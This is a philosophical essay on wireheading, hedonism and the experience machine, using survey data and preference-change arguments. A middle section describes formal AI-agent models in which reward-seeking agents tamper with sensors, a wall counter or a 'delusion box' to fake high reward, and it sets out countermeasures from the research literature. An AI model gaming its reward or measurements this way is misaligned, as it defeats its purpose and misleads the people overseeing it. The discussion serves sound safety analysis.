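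Sober (1992) objected more generally that Butler's premises concern what people want, whereas hedonism about motivation concerns why they want it. A man who goes out to dinner may want the food only because he expects to enjoy it. He needs an appetite to enjoy it, as Butler says, but enjoyment can still be his final aim. He might go for a walk first to make himself hungry. Butler's argument therefore can't prove that people value anything besides pleasure.

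Even so, Tilley (2018), in *Butler's Stone*, thinks the argument is important because it blocks an inference that many people find persuasive, which is meant to show that pleasure is the only thing we want for its own sake. The argument from approval seems to depend on a similar inference. People notice that they are pleased when they get what they want, and conclude that they wanted to be pleased. But if a woman wants her friend to win an election and he does, she will be pleased because she wanted him to win. We would expect her to be pleased if she valued his success, so her pleasure can't show that she valued only the pleasure.

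### Can neuroscience settle it?

Muehlhauser thinks that people can value things other than pleasure. When people tell him that everything humans do comes from a desire for pleasure, he starts with a thought experiment. Scientists could connect your brain to a machine that gave you the greatest possible pleasure for the rest of an unusually long life, then launch you and the machine into deep space at nearly the speed of light so that nobody could ever interfere. He says most people tell him they would refuse. He admits that people can misjudge their own desires from reactions like this, so he turns to the brain for better evidence.

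That evidence is the separation between wanting and liking. Muehlhauser adds two findings to those from Berridge's group. People with Parkinson's disease have lost many of their dopamine neurons but enjoy chocolate milk as much as anyone, and drugs that block dopamine make people want amphetamine and cocaine less without taking away the pleasure. He suggests that we easily confuse wanting with liking because a single neuron in the ventral pallidum can carry signals for both. He concludes that neuroscience has confirmed that we desire more than pleasure.

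His findings count against one simple form of hedonism, on which the strength of a desire always matches the pleasure its object gives, but they don't establish what people value. Hunger and the enjoyment of food may depend on different chemicals in the brain, yet someone may still go to a restaurant for the enjoyment. The "wanting" in these experiments is also only a craving. If a smoker wishes he could get rid of his craving, a device that never satisfied it would not leave any of his values unfulfilled.

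A commenter on Muehlhauser's essay objected that if people want the dopamine as well as the pleasure, a proper wireheading machine could stimulate the circuits for wanting and learning along with the circuit for liking. But this would create new desires or strengthen old ones, not satisfy them. If Mara wants a friend to get well, a current that makes her want it twice as much doesn't help the friend recover. The commenter is right, though, that separate circuits don't by themselves show that she values travel, company or anything else outside her head.

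### Two kinds of agent

The distinction is blurred in neuroscience but easy to state for an artificial agent, because its designer decides what it will maximise. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) define two kinds of agent. Both estimate the probability P(*s* | *a*) that each act *a* they could perform will lead to a state of the world *s*, but they score the result differently.

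A utility agent has a function *u* that gives every state of the world a score, and it chooses the act with the highest expected score:

Value of *a* = the sum, over all states *s*, of P(*s* | *a*) × *u*(*s*)

A reward agent has a sensor that reports a number *r*, and it chooses the act with the highest expected reading:

Value of *a* = the sum, over all states *s* and readings *r*, of P(*s* | *a*) × P(*r* | *s*) × *r*

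Suppose a factory machine has two plans, and a counter on the wall displays the number of paperclips it has made. Plan A makes 1,000 clips, and the counter reads 1,000. Plan B makes none but sets the counter to 1,000,000. A utility agent that scores states by the number of clips in them gives A 1,000 and B zero, so it makes clips. A reward agent that takes its reward from the counter gives A 1,000 and B 1,000,000, so it tampers with the counter. Neither agent has made a mistake, since both correctly predict what each plan would do, including that plan B makes no clips.

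The reward agent would choose plan B even if the tampering would probably fail. If the tampering works with probability *p* and the counter otherwise stays at zero, plan B's expected reading is 1,000,000 × *p*, which is more than 1,000 whenever *p* is above one in a thousand. For the utility agent, plan B is worth nothing at any value of *p*.

The utility agent values clips rather than a high estimate of clips, even though it has no direct access to clips and must work with an estimate, which is a number inside the machine. Suppose we add a plan C, in which the machine rewrites its own memory so that it will believe it has made a million clips. It has to judge this plan with its current memory, so it predicts a false belief and no clips. Plan C therefore scores zero and the machine rejects it, even though the plan would give it a high estimate later.

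The utility agent's behavior is the clearest answer to the argument from approval. According to that argument, Mara's reactions must be what she values, because she can judge things only through them. The utility agent can also judge plans only through its own internal scores, yet it turns down a plan that would corrupt its estimates without producing what it scores. So the conclusion doesn't follow for agents in general, and some further fact about people would be needed to make it true of them.

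Everitt and Hutter compare their two agents to the two sides of the experience machine debate, saying that the reward agent would enter the machine and the utility agent would not. But the utility agent's choice depends on what its utility function assigns value to. Its own mind is part of the world, so the function could assign value only to its own pleasure. Such an agent would accept the bliss implant and get exactly what it valued. The parents Tomasik describes value their children's happiness as well as their own, so the implant would fulfil only some of their values.

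The reward agent's reward is a number from a sensor, and nothing in the definition implies that a high number feels good, so it would also be a mistake to treat the agent as a model of someone who loves pleasure.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which agents would fool themselves if they could. They imagined a "delusion box" between an agent and the rest of the world. The agent can program the box to change anything that reaches its senses, or leave it alone and see things as they are. Ring and Orseau considered four ideal agents with unlimited computing power, each trying to maximise something different.

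The first agent seeks reward, and it programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 for ever, even before it is certain that the box exists. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the box existing, and *m* the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth more than *p*. Ring and Orseau allow that ordinary effort might earn the full reward if there is no box, so leaving the box alone is worth less than *pm* + (1 − *p*). Using the box is therefore worth more than leaving it alone once *p* is greater than 1/(2 − *m*). For example, an agent that expected an average reward of 0.5 from ordinary effort if the box existed would start using the box by the time it was two-thirds sure that the box existed.

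The second agent, which seeks a goal, also uses the box, because Ring and Orseau define its goal in terms of what it observes. An agent whose goal is to see a summit can program the box to show it one, which is usually quicker than climbing. Having a goal therefore doesn't stop an agent from using the box this way unless the goal concerns the world and not just the agent's view of it. The third agent tries to predict what it will observe next, so it has the box show it something easy to predict.

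Only the fourth agent, which seeks knowledge, doesn't use the box constantly. It gains most from observations it couldn't have predicted, and it can't learn much from a program it wrote itself. This matters for Mara, who says she cares about understanding the world. If she wants to feel that she understands it, the bliss implant might give her that feeling, but if she wants to find things out, the implant is as little use to her as the box is to the fourth agent.

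Ring and Orseau compare using the delusion box to human drug use, but they note that their reward-seeking agent, unlike a human user, can still reason and receive information. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents are more like people on drugs because they have to replace their real observations with invented ones.

Everitt and Hutter consider an agent that doesn't yet know what it should value and treats reward as evidence about it. This is closer to the argument from approval, in which people learn what they value from how things feel. In one of their examples, a chess program assigns a probability of 2/3 to losing being bad (a score of −1) and 1/3 to losing being good (a score of +1). A neutral position scores 0 either way. Given these beliefs, the expected value of losing is (2/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 1) = −1/3, so the program should prefer the neutral position.

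But the program can also lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report a reward of 1. It would then treat the reading as proof that losing was good all along, and so value the act at 1. A program that simply maximises this value will choose to lose. It falsifies the evidence about which scale is right and picks the easiest one to satisfy, rather than falsifying its score on a scale it already accepted.

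Everitt and Hutter prevent this by restricting the agent to acts for which the probability it gives to observing each reward matches the probability implied by its current beliefs about value. The program assigns a probability of only one-third to losing deserving a reward of 1, but it would be certain to see a 1 with the sensor rigged to show 1, so the restriction rules the act out. They compare the trick to looking in the fridge for milk while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes. Seeing milk in the fridge should make you more confident that it's there, but merely deciding to look shouldn't change your confidence.

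A small simulation included twenty possible states, some of which distorted the reward signal. The reward agent always went to a state with a sensor fixed at the maximum, while the restricted agent could usually choose only among states that did not distort the signal.

The fulfilment side can accept all this mathematics and still say that Mara's feelings are what she values. But the chess example shows that it is at least as natural to treat her feelings as evidence of what she values. If they are her best evidence, she has a reason to protect them from distortion. Someone whose electrode made astronomy, laundry and traffic jams feel equally wonderful could not use those feelings to find out whether she cared about astronomy.

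### Which kind of agent is a person?

None of this shows whether a human being is more like the utility agent or the reward agent. Ring and Orseau, and Everitt and Hutter, stipulate what an agent maximises and then work out what it would do. Inferring what a person maximises from what she does is much harder, because the two kinds of agent usually behave alike. If the counter can't be tampered with, a machine built to maximise clips and a machine built to maximise the counter's reading will both make clips all day. Similarly, in ordinary life Mara sees her friends and enjoys it, as she would whether she valued her friends or the enjoyment.

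In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) tries to answer this question for himself by introspection. He calls the delusion box a precise analogy to the bar that Olds and Milner's rats pressed, but he doesn't think he works like the reward agent. He says he avoids methamphetamine addiction because he predicts it would make him stop caring about his health, his wife and other people close to him, all of which he cares about now. This is some evidence, and he may well be right about himself. But an agent that cared only about its own lifetime pleasure would also have good reason to avoid methamphetamine. His example would be stronger evidence if the drug were as safe and permanent as Mara's implant.

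An agent that learns by reward may or may not choose its actions by predicting reward, depending on how it is built. The fact that human brains learn by reward therefore doesn't show that humans are reward agents. The undated blog post *You misunderstand wireheading* calls that inference a mathematical mistake. In the learning systems it describes, reward changes how an agent is disposed to act, but the agent does not predict which act will bring the most reward. It does the sorts of things that brought reward in the past. A person who worked like this would have no urge to use an electrode she had never tried, though she might find it irresistible after one use. The post is too sweeping, since Everitt and Hutter's reward agent does predict future reward and choose accordingly.

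A person may also be a mixture. Mara could be a reward agent about chocolate and a utility agent about her friends, or she could have habits that don't aim at anything. To find out, a judge would need to see her choose in a case where the feeling is separated from the thing it is usually about, as the counter is from the clips in plan B. She rarely faces such choices in everyday life.

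## What refusing the experience machine shows about a person's values

Nozick's experience machine is an imaginary choice between feelings and the things they are usually about. A person who cared only about how her life felt would have no reason to refuse the machine. Most people say they would refuse it, and for decades philosophers treated this as close to conclusive evidence against hedonism. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, lists some 28 authors who had stated or implied that the machine refutes hedonism or any theory on which only mental states matter. Since about 2010, he and others have surveyed students, online workers and philosophers about the machine, and their results have made refusal much harder to interpret.

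### Nozick's two versions

In Nozick's 1974 version of the experience machine, you pick two years of experiences from a large library, spend them in the tank, and come out for ten minutes or ten hours to pick the next two years. He tried to rule out some irrelevant reasons for refusing. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside, and a few moments of distress beforehand shouldn't matter much compared with a lifetime of bliss.

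Nozick thought people would have three reasons to refuse the machine. They want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, whereas someone who has floated in a tank for years is "an indeterminate blob", and there is no answer to whether he is kind or brave. They also don't want to be confined to a world made up by humans, with no contact with any deeper reality. Nozick then imagined other machines that would meet some of these objections, including a "transformation machine" that gives you the character you want and a "result machine" that has whatever effect on the world you would have had. He was most disturbed that all these machines would live our lives for us.

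The version in *The examined life* (1989) removes more distractions. You enter for the rest of your life, without breaks, and forget that you chose to. Friendly, trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide the machines. Nozick also makes his question more exact, asking whether life in the machine would be the best life, or tie for the best, not whether it would be better than a life of torture. Someone who refuses can therefore still value pleasure highly. As he remarks, we would not plug into "an anesthetizing machine either".

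### From refusing to valuing

The experience machine argument against hedonism first infers from most people's refusal to plug in that they value contact with reality, then infers from this that contact with reality is good for people. Lorenzo Buscicchi, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, points out that the second step is invalid as a deduction. Even if most people value wealth, it doesn't follow that anyone who doesn't is making a mistake. He thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation, which is that so many people care about reality because it really is valuable.

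The first step is also an inference to the best explanation. A judge needs only this step at this stage, since Mara could value something even if it did her no good. According to Bramble, the philosopher Fred Feldman thinks Nozick took only the first step in 1974, when he wrote about what "matters to us" and never mentioned well-being. Bramble thinks Nozick meant more than that. In the 1989 version, Nozick asks about the best life, which supports Bramble's reading.

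Some objections to using the experience machine against hedonism matter less if the question is only what people value. Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, says she would refuse because she would never find out what happened to the people she loves. She thinks this makes her refusal poor evidence against hedonism, because she would want to know even if knowing did her no good. But her refusal does show that she values something besides pleasant experiences.

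A more important objection is that people may refuse because wires in the skull frighten them or because they dislike change. Bramble replies that Nozick could accept this, because we can set aside what we would choose and ask directly whether plugging in seems best for someone. That may save the argument about well-being, but it doesn't help to establish what people value, because the evidence for that is the choice itself.

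### How many refuse, and what reasons they give

Weijers surveyed four classes of first-year students, two in philosophy and two in marketing. He gave each student one of seven versions of the experience machine scenario and asked them to make a choice and briefly explain it. Of the 79 students who read Nozick's 1974 version, 66 (84 per cent) preferred reality.

Buscicchi reports that 34 per cent of these refusers showed imaginative resistance, meaning that they rejected something the story had told them. For example, people worry that the machine will break down or be less blissful than promised. Researchers can detect this only from people's explanations, because someone who doubts the machine and someone who values reality give the same answer. Another 10 per cent seemed to have added something to the story, such as that the machine was scary or unnatural. Buscicchi thinks it unfair to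 count "unnatural" as a mistake, since the artificial world was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing. A further 9 per cent said that coming out every two years would be depressing, an objection that someone who cared only about pleasure could also make.

A third of the 66 who refused is about 22 people. If all of them would have plugged in after accepting the scenario as described, 44 of the 79 students, or 56 per cent, would still have refused. If the 9 per cent who disliked the breaks had also plugged in, refusals would have fallen to just under half. It is unlikely that everyone in either group would have switched, so imaginative resistance probably doesn't explain most of the refusals, but it suggests that 84 per cent is too high.

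In 2018, Löhr used several versions of the machine to test whether philosophers follow the thought experiment's rules better than lay people do. According to Buscicchi's summary, among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of philosophers and 39 per cent of lay people rejected part of the story or added to it. The philosophers also gave inconsistent answers to different versions, and were only slightly more consistent than the lay people.

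A judge should ignore answers about faulty machinery, but some of the other answers are more informative than they look. One philosopher wrote "I cannot ignore my husband and son", and another wrote that their girlfriend would be sad. Both broke the thought experiment's instruction to disregard other people. But someone who can't ignore a husband and son even when instructed to probably values them for more than the pleasure of their company.

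The largest set of answers about the experience machine comes from *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, in which Bourget and Chalmers put 100 questions to 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 1,642 of them answered whether they would enter the machine. About 77 per cent said no or leaned that way, 13 per cent said yes or leaned that way, and 10 per cent gave some other answer. In PhilPapers' *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers wonder whether they should have asked what it is rational to do. Asking whether people would enter is a better way to learn what they value.

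But textbooks have presented refusal as the right answer for decades, and Buscicchi suspects this affects what philosophers say. Nozick had a similar suspicion about people who accept. He asked them to notice whether their first impulse was to refuse, and whether they changed their minds only after remembering a theory that only experience can matter.

Fewer people refuse outside philosophy departments and lecture halls. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) surveyed 140 online workers in the United States. He told them that they had already tried the machine and found it vastly more enjoyable than ordinary life, and 58 per cent refused a permanent place in it. Both the sample and the wording differed from his earlier test, so it is unclear which lowered the refusal rate. He also found that people who had felt depressed in the past week were more likely to accept, but warned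 that he had tested many variables without correcting for multiple comparisons.

### Already in the machine

People sometimes refuse a change only because they irrationally prefer to keep things as they are, which psychologists call status quo bias. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, gives the example of students who were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling in a survey. About half must have received the one they liked less, but only about 10 per cent took the chance to swap. In another study, some electricity customers had a reliable but expensive supply and others had a cheaper one that failed more often. Both groups saw the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent of each group preferred the combination they already had, and only 6 per cent preferred the other group's.

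People are usually unaware of their status quo bias, so they won't give it as a reason for refusing Nozick's machine. Researchers can test for it by asking people to imagine that they are already in the machine. Those who refused because they value reality should choose to leave, while those who refused because they dislike change should choose to stay.

de Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tried this on undergraduates who had never studied philosophy. As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes the story, a man in a black jacket and sunglasses comes to your door on a Saturday morning. He apologises for a mix-up, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like him to unplug you. There were three versions, with 24 students reading each. When the story gave no details about real life, 54 per cent wanted to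 return to it. When they would wake up in a maximum-security prison, only 13 per cent did. When they would wake up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50 per cent did.

De Brigard concluded that people value the life they are used to, whether or not it is real. In a later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he adds risk aversion as another possible reason for refusing Nozick's offer, and points out that people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. Edmonds (2025) describes a variation on the experience machine in *Thought experiment 8*. The machine stops for an advertisement, and you can either go back in with no memory of the interruption or stay out and be less happy.

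De Brigard's results are less dramatic than some accounts suggest. Buscicchi gives only the 13 per cent from the prison version, which makes it look as if nearly everyone abandoned reality once the starting point was reversed. In the version without details, which is the fairest comparison with Nozick's, 13 of 24 students chose reality even though status quo bias would have encouraged them to stay in the machine. De Brigard never gave Nozick's own version to the same students, so nobody knows how many of them would have refused it. As Weijers says, some of the gap between his 84 per cent and De Brigard's figures may come from differences between the students.

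Hawkins also objects that De Brigard's machine gives people the life they have had so far, which for most people is a mixture of good and bad, rather than the best experiences they could have. A student who cared only about pleasure might therefore leave the machine for Monaco, and one who cared a great deal about reality might still prefer an ordinary life in the machine to prison. The three versions show that people care how good their lives will be, but are a poor test of whether people care about anything else.

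The students may also have been motivated by attachment to their friends and families rather than by a preference for the status quo. Basil Smith raised this objection in 2011, and Weijers's own example illustrates it. In the example, you wake up in reality and find that most of the people you love don't exist there. Your father does, but after a few conversations you realize he isn't the person you know as Dad. Many people would take the pill that sends them back to their old life.

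In his 2018 survey, Weijers gave a second group of 101 online workers the original offer but added that their family and friends had all accepted machines of their own and could no longer be reached. Refusals fell from 58 to 32 per cent. Many people therefore seem to value something outside their own heads, as Nozick thought, but it is mostly their family and friends rather than reality in general. About a third still refused, even though they would never see anyone they loved again and the machine would have given them convincing copies.

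The same explanation works less well for people who go back into the machine. Anyone who knowingly returns to a simulated father gets only the experience of having a father. Some people may return out of loyalty to someone they can't quite believe is unreal. But returning could also mean that they want the experience itself, at least when no real family is available.

### Choosing for a stranger

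Weijers tried to remove the bias from both sides with a story about a stranger called Boris. Boris has just learned that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches, and that nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose the machine or reality for the rest of his life. Weijers asked what would be best for Boris himself. About 55 per cent of the 77 students who read this version chose the machine, compared with 16 per cent who accepted Nozick's offer for themselves.

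Weijers's 2018 slides divide this difference of about 40 points into three parts. Rewriting the story to remove irrelevant worries, while still asking people about themselves, accounts for 16 points. Asking them to choose for a stranger accounts for another 12, and saying the stranger has already spent half their time in the machine accounts for the last 12. By this count, status quo bias accounts for at least 12 points, or about 24 if choosing for someone else also reduces the bias.

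A different explanation of the middle step is that the students knew what they cared about but not what Boris cared about. Almost everyone likes pleasure, so it is a safe choice for a stranger, just as money is a safe present for someone you have never met. A student could send Boris into the machine for this reason and still refuse it herself because she wants to finish her degree and see her sister. Asking her about a stranger may remove her bias, but her answer would not show what she values in her own life.

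Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that the students who chose the machine for Boris need not be hedonists. They may think that living in reality is good for him but that so much extra pleasure outweighs it. To test this, Rowland gave 81 online workers a new version in which Boris will be equally happy either way, and 73 (90 per cent) said he should choose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or believed that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

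Buscicchi argues that this experiment is seriously flawed because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland had partly anticipated this objection. Only one of the 73 participants said in the explanation that it made no difference, and if many had been indifferent, they should have split about evenly between the two boxes.

Buscicchi's other objection is harder to answer. In Rowland's version, people give up no pleasure by choosing reality, so anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that reality matters will choose it. The 90 per cent result shows that most people give reality some weight, but that weight could be tiny. Nozick's version is a better test of how much they care, because they have to give up a great deal of pleasure to stay out of the machine.

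The philosophers Roger Crisp and Eden Lin also compare lives that feel the same, but they don't ask anyone to choose whether to plug in. Hawkins retells Crisp's case with twins. Molly lives happily to 100 in the real world, while scientists connect Polly to a machine at birth and give her an experience identical to Molly's at every moment. If only experience matters, their lives are equally good, but many people think Molly's is better. Both lives are already over, so nobody comparing them has to worry about machines breaking down or giving up a familiar life.

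Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reply that people may prefer Molly's life because she did some good in the world and Polly didn't, which is a moral difference rather than a difference in how well the twins' lives went for them. But if we want to know what people value, it hardly matters whether morality affects their answer. Someone who admires Molly for really helping people probably values doing so. The twins are less useful for judging someone's values for another reason, which is that people can think Polly missed something without wanting it much themselves. It would be more revealing to ask Mara which twin she would rather have been, and how much happier Polly's life would have to be to change her mind.

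### What carries over to an electrode

Unlike the experience machine, an electrode that stimulates pleasure does not imitate friendship or achievement, so a person's refusal of the machine applies to the electrode only if her reason for refusing does too.

The objection to being deceived doesn't apply to the bliss implant, and neither does the worry that the machine would erase a person's memory of plugging in and that she might not survive as the same person. Other reasons for refusing the machine apply at least as strongly to the implant. If she wants to write a novel and not just feel as if she were writing one, the implant won't help, because she won't write anything. Nozick's remark that someone floating in the tank is an "indeterminate blob" also fits her, since with no attention to spare she would have little chance to be witty or kind.

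We learn even less about people's attitudes to the electrode when they accept the machine. The people who accepted Weijers's offer expected varied experiences, including occasional grief and improved versions of their favourite people, none of which the bliss implant provides. Nozick doubted that people want even happiness all the time, because they also want to be moved by tragedy or to understand something deeply, and these feel quite different from joy. He thought they would give up some happiness to avoid a life of "mindless pleasures". So defenders of the fulfilment view can't assume that the 42 per cent who accepted the machine would also accept the bliss implant.

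One experiment did ask about pleasure without a virtual world. Buscicchi reports that Inglis (2021) described a machine that produces a constant high like heroin's, and a future in which every sentient being is connected to one. Only 5.3 per cent of the participants, at a Chinese university, agreed that this was a good future that we should want to achieve. But the question was about everyone's future, so people may have been thinking about what would be right for the world rather than what they wanted for themselves. Some may also have imagined the machine would be boring, although by definition it can't be.

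The "experience pill" comes closer to the mood implant than the machine does. Hindriks and Douven (2018) gave some people a short version of Nozick's story, and 71 per cent refused the machine. When they replaced the machine with a pill, 47 per cent refused. According to Buscicchi, the pill changes how people feel but not how they perceive the world, so they would go on living among real people and doing real things, but with much more pleasure.

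This suggests that many people refuse the machine because it would take them out of the world, not because they object to artificial pleasure. The evidence isn't decisive, because pills are more familiar than tanks and electrodes, and some people may have changed their answer because the pill frightened them less. Buscicchi thinks the pill raises a different question from Nozick's, about whether people want their feelings to suit their circumstances. That makes the pill useful for judging wireheading, since the mood implant raises the same question.

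The 47 per cent who refused the pill may have disliked the idea of taking drugs, or they may have wanted feelings that fit what was happening to them. Nozick thought that people want at least their important emotions to be fitting. Someone with this desire would not want to feel cheerful at her father's funeral, even if the cheerfulness did no harm and she knew what caused it.

### What Mara's answers would show

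The surveys give a judge only a weak starting assumption about Mara. Depending on the wording and the sample, between 58 and 84 per cent of people refuse Nozick's offer, so she would probably refuse it too, and would probably give some weight to things other than her feelings. But a substantial minority accept, and we can't tell from the description of Mara which group she belongs to. Her own answers would be much better evidence, if the judge asked her about more than one version of the case.

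Suppose Mara refuses the machine. The judge should first ask why. If she is afraid that it will break, her refusal isn't evidence of whether she values her friends or only the pleasure of seeing them. If she objects that she would never know how her friends were getting on, that is good evidence that she values more than the pleasure. The judge could then ask her to imagine that she has been in the machine all along. If she would still choose reality, knowing that it would be less pleasant, status quo bias can't be the explanation. If she would stay, the judge should be less confident about her first answer, but should find out what she thinks she would lose by leaving before attributing it to bias.

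Another useful question is what she would do if all her friends had gone into machines of their own. If she would follow them into one, she probably values her friends themselves but cares less than she thought about understanding the world. If she would stay outside to keep reading, she probably does value understanding for its own sake. Either value would give her a reason to refuse the bliss implant, which would take away both her friends and her reading. Her answer wouldn't show, though, that this reason was stronger than her desire for pleasure.

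Her answers about the machine would help little in judging the mood implant. With the implant, she would still see her real friends and learn about the real world, so she could refuse Nozick's machine for every reason he gave and still accept the implant. The judge would do better to ask her about the pill and the funeral.

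## Whose preference decides, the agent's before or after the change?

Mara refuses the bliss implant because she wants to keep her friends and go on learning about the world. Suppose the clinic mixes up its records and gives her the implant anyway. A month later, the staff turn the current down long enough to ask whether to remove the implant, and she tells them to leave it in. They have already tested for craving, and her answer seems to come from the pleasure rather than craving. Supporters of the fulfilment view can say she has discovered what she wanted all along, while those who hold the corruption view can say the implant has changed what she wants, so her answer is no evidence of what she wanted before.

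A judge could side with the agent's preference before the change or her preference after it. The judge could also use the agent's informed preference, which is what she would prefer if she knew everything relevant, including how each life feels. The judge could also consider the agent's desires about her own desires, such as a wish never to stop missing her friends.

### What Dai and Sotala disagreed about

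In 2010, readers of LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, debated whether a "friendly AI", an imagined machine that serves human wishes, should wirehead people. Many said they didn't want it. The programmer Wei Dai suggested that people who had never tried wireheading shouldn't be so sure, because a friendly AI might conclude that they would prefer it if they knew how it felt.

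In *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead*, Sotala (2010) argued against the claim that anyone who refuses wireheading is mistaken because wireheads would want to stay wireheads. Dai pointed out that he hadn't said this, and Sotala added a correction. Dai had given authority to what people would prefer if they knew more, while the claim Sotala attacked gives it to what they would prefer after the operation. Dai also said he had never suggested wireheading anyone by force.

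Sotala argues that people can be wrong about whether they will like something but not about whether they want it. If Mara doesn't want the implant today but wants it next month because it has changed her brain, that doesn't show she was wrong today. With the right technology, a surgeon could make anyone want anything. Two implants might give equal pleasure but leave one user desperate to keep the implant and the other wanting it to stop.

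Sotala describes an "anti-wirehead", a person whom a surgeon has rewired to feel excruciating pain and to want to stay in that state. If the pain stops, he compulsively tries to get it back. He would refuse to have the rewiring reversed as firmly as Mara refuses to have her implant removed. If her refusal showed that she had been wrong to turn down the implant, his would show that he had been wrong to want to avoid agony.

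Whether such a person is possible may depend on what "want" means. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, holds that pain, in the sense that matters, is always unwanted while one is feeling it. If the anti-wirehead really wants his sensations, then perhaps they aren't agony. But Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes being disposed to try to get something from being genuinely attracted to it. The anti-wirehead could be disposed to seek his agony while finding nothing attractive in it.

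A hedonist can accept all this and say that the anti-wirehead is badly off because he is in pain, while Mara is well off because she is in bliss. This reasonable answer relies on her pleasure, not on her refusal to give it up. The example therefore undermines the argument from her later preference without showing that the implant is bad for her.

A commenter tested Sotala's claim with the example of a man who doesn't want to try sushi, gives in to a friend, loves it, and eats it all the time afterwards. We would naturally say he was mistaken about sushi, although his story has the same outline as Mara's. Another commenter suggested that the difference is in what each person expected. The man wrongly expected to find sushi disgusting, while someone who refuses wireheading usually expects, correctly, that it would feel wonderful. The first commenter also described a committed vegetarian who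 is forced to eat beef and likes it so much that he can't stop, to his great distress. His enjoyment doesn't show that he was wrong to refuse, because his reason for refusing had nothing to do with the taste.

Dai answered Sotala by listing eight ways wants can change. He thought we should accept changes that come from working out a logical consequence, learning new evidence or correcting an old error in reasoning, and reject those that come from a new error or accidental brain damage. Forgetting, deliberate physical changes and anything else would depend on the case. Dai counted his own suggestion as new evidence, since the friendly AI would only be asking what people would want if they knew how wireheading felt. If it asked the same question about anti-wireheading, people would obviously not want it.

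Sotala doubted that knowing how wireheading felt would change much, because remembering a happy day doesn't make you as happy as you were on the day. If Mara had only the memory of bliss, she would know only that it was far better than any other pleasure, which she had already been told. Dai replied with an example in which you choose between two ice cream flavours you have never tasted, and pick the red one because you like red. A friendly AI then tells you that you would choose the blue one if you knew how they tasted. Dai suggested that you would switch.

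Sotala agreed that he would switch, because he already wanted the ice cream that tasted best and had just learned which one it was. But someone might want the best ice cream as long as it isn't blue, and the AI's news would give that person no reason to switch to a blue one. Similarly, Mara might want the best life she can have as long as the enjoyment doesn't come from an electrode. Whether Dai's kind of information should change her mind therefore depends on what she already wanted.

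One reader called a preference like this neurotic. He argued that Mara would probably welcome a small improvement to her mind, and then another, until she was one step from being a wirehead and could see that the last step was worth taking. But each step may change her standards as well as her mood, so she may approve of the last step only because the earlier ones changed how she judges it. Another reader said he wouldn't trust "the man that the man I want to be, would want to be".

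Sotala's argument doesn't fully support his title. He shows that Mara isn't wrong today just because she comes to want the implant next month, but she could still be wrong about what she wants today, since people often misjudge their own motives. When readers pointed this out, Sotala said he had meant "want" in a narrow sense and accepted that in the everyday sense people can be mistaken about what they want.

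### Weighing the earlier preference against the later one

The later preference might deserve more weight, even though it doesn't prove that the earlier one was a mistake. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes a philosopher who can either teach at Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and who will prefer whichever life he chooses. Bykvist concludes that how good a life is for you depends on how you feel about it while you are living it, and that how you would feel about a life you never lead is irrelevant.

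To apply this to Mara, suppose that these numbers show how strongly she favours each life, with zero for indifference and negative numbers for dislike:

| Who is judging | Her ordinary life | Life with the implant |
|---|---|---|
| Mara without the implant | 10 | −5 |
| Mara with the implant | 2 | 20 |

Bykvist would compare the 10 that Mara gives her ordinary life while living it with the 20 that she gives the implant while she has it, and ignore the other two numbers. On that basis, the implant is better for her. Parfit reasons similarly about choosing between a party and an evening at home reading *King Lear*. He would regret neither, but if he would be mildly glad to have gone to the party and very glad to have stayed at home, then staying at home would be the better evening for him.

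This comparison works only if both Maras use the same scale, and it is hard to see how to check that her 20 is really twice her earlier 10. A reader of Sotala's post suggested a more cautious rule that scores each life by the lower of the two judgements. Her ordinary life would then score 2 and the implant −5, so she should refuse. But if the numbers only represent what she prefers, we can add 100 to both of the earlier Mara's numbers without changing her preference. Her ordinary life would still score 2, but the implant would now score 20, so under the same rule she should accept.

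Bykvist's conclusion is also about what is good for Mara, which may differ from what she values. And it depends on what it means to "favour" a life. The anti-wirehead favours his life if that only requires trying to keep it, but not if he also has to be glad of it.

St. Jules (2024), in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, defends the agent's preference before the change with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Arneson. Arneson is happily married to Sam and loves philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would make him abandon all of this for a life of reading about science, in which he would be happier and satisfy more of his desires. Taking the pill would mean abandoning things he already cares about, while refusing it would not mean ignoring the new desires, because they would never exist. St. Jules asks why desires that Arneson would have only if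 he took the pill should count as a reason to take it.

The same is true of Mara before the operation. If she never gets the implant, there will never be a later Mara who wants to keep it. A judge could compromise by letting new desires outweigh existing ones only when the gain is very large. St. Jules rejects this compromise. It would also give Mara little protection, because intense pleasure that never fades would be a very large gain.

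But as a general rule, St. Jules's argument would make some ordinary choices look strange. People who have never much wanted children may expect to love the ones they have, and it seems reasonable for them to take that into account. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, thinks of a person as a collective of past, present and future selves. The present self makes the decisions and may give its own values somewhat more weight, but it should also consider theirs. On this view the later Mara's values count, though it is unclear how much weight to give a self that will exist only if the decision is the one it prefers.

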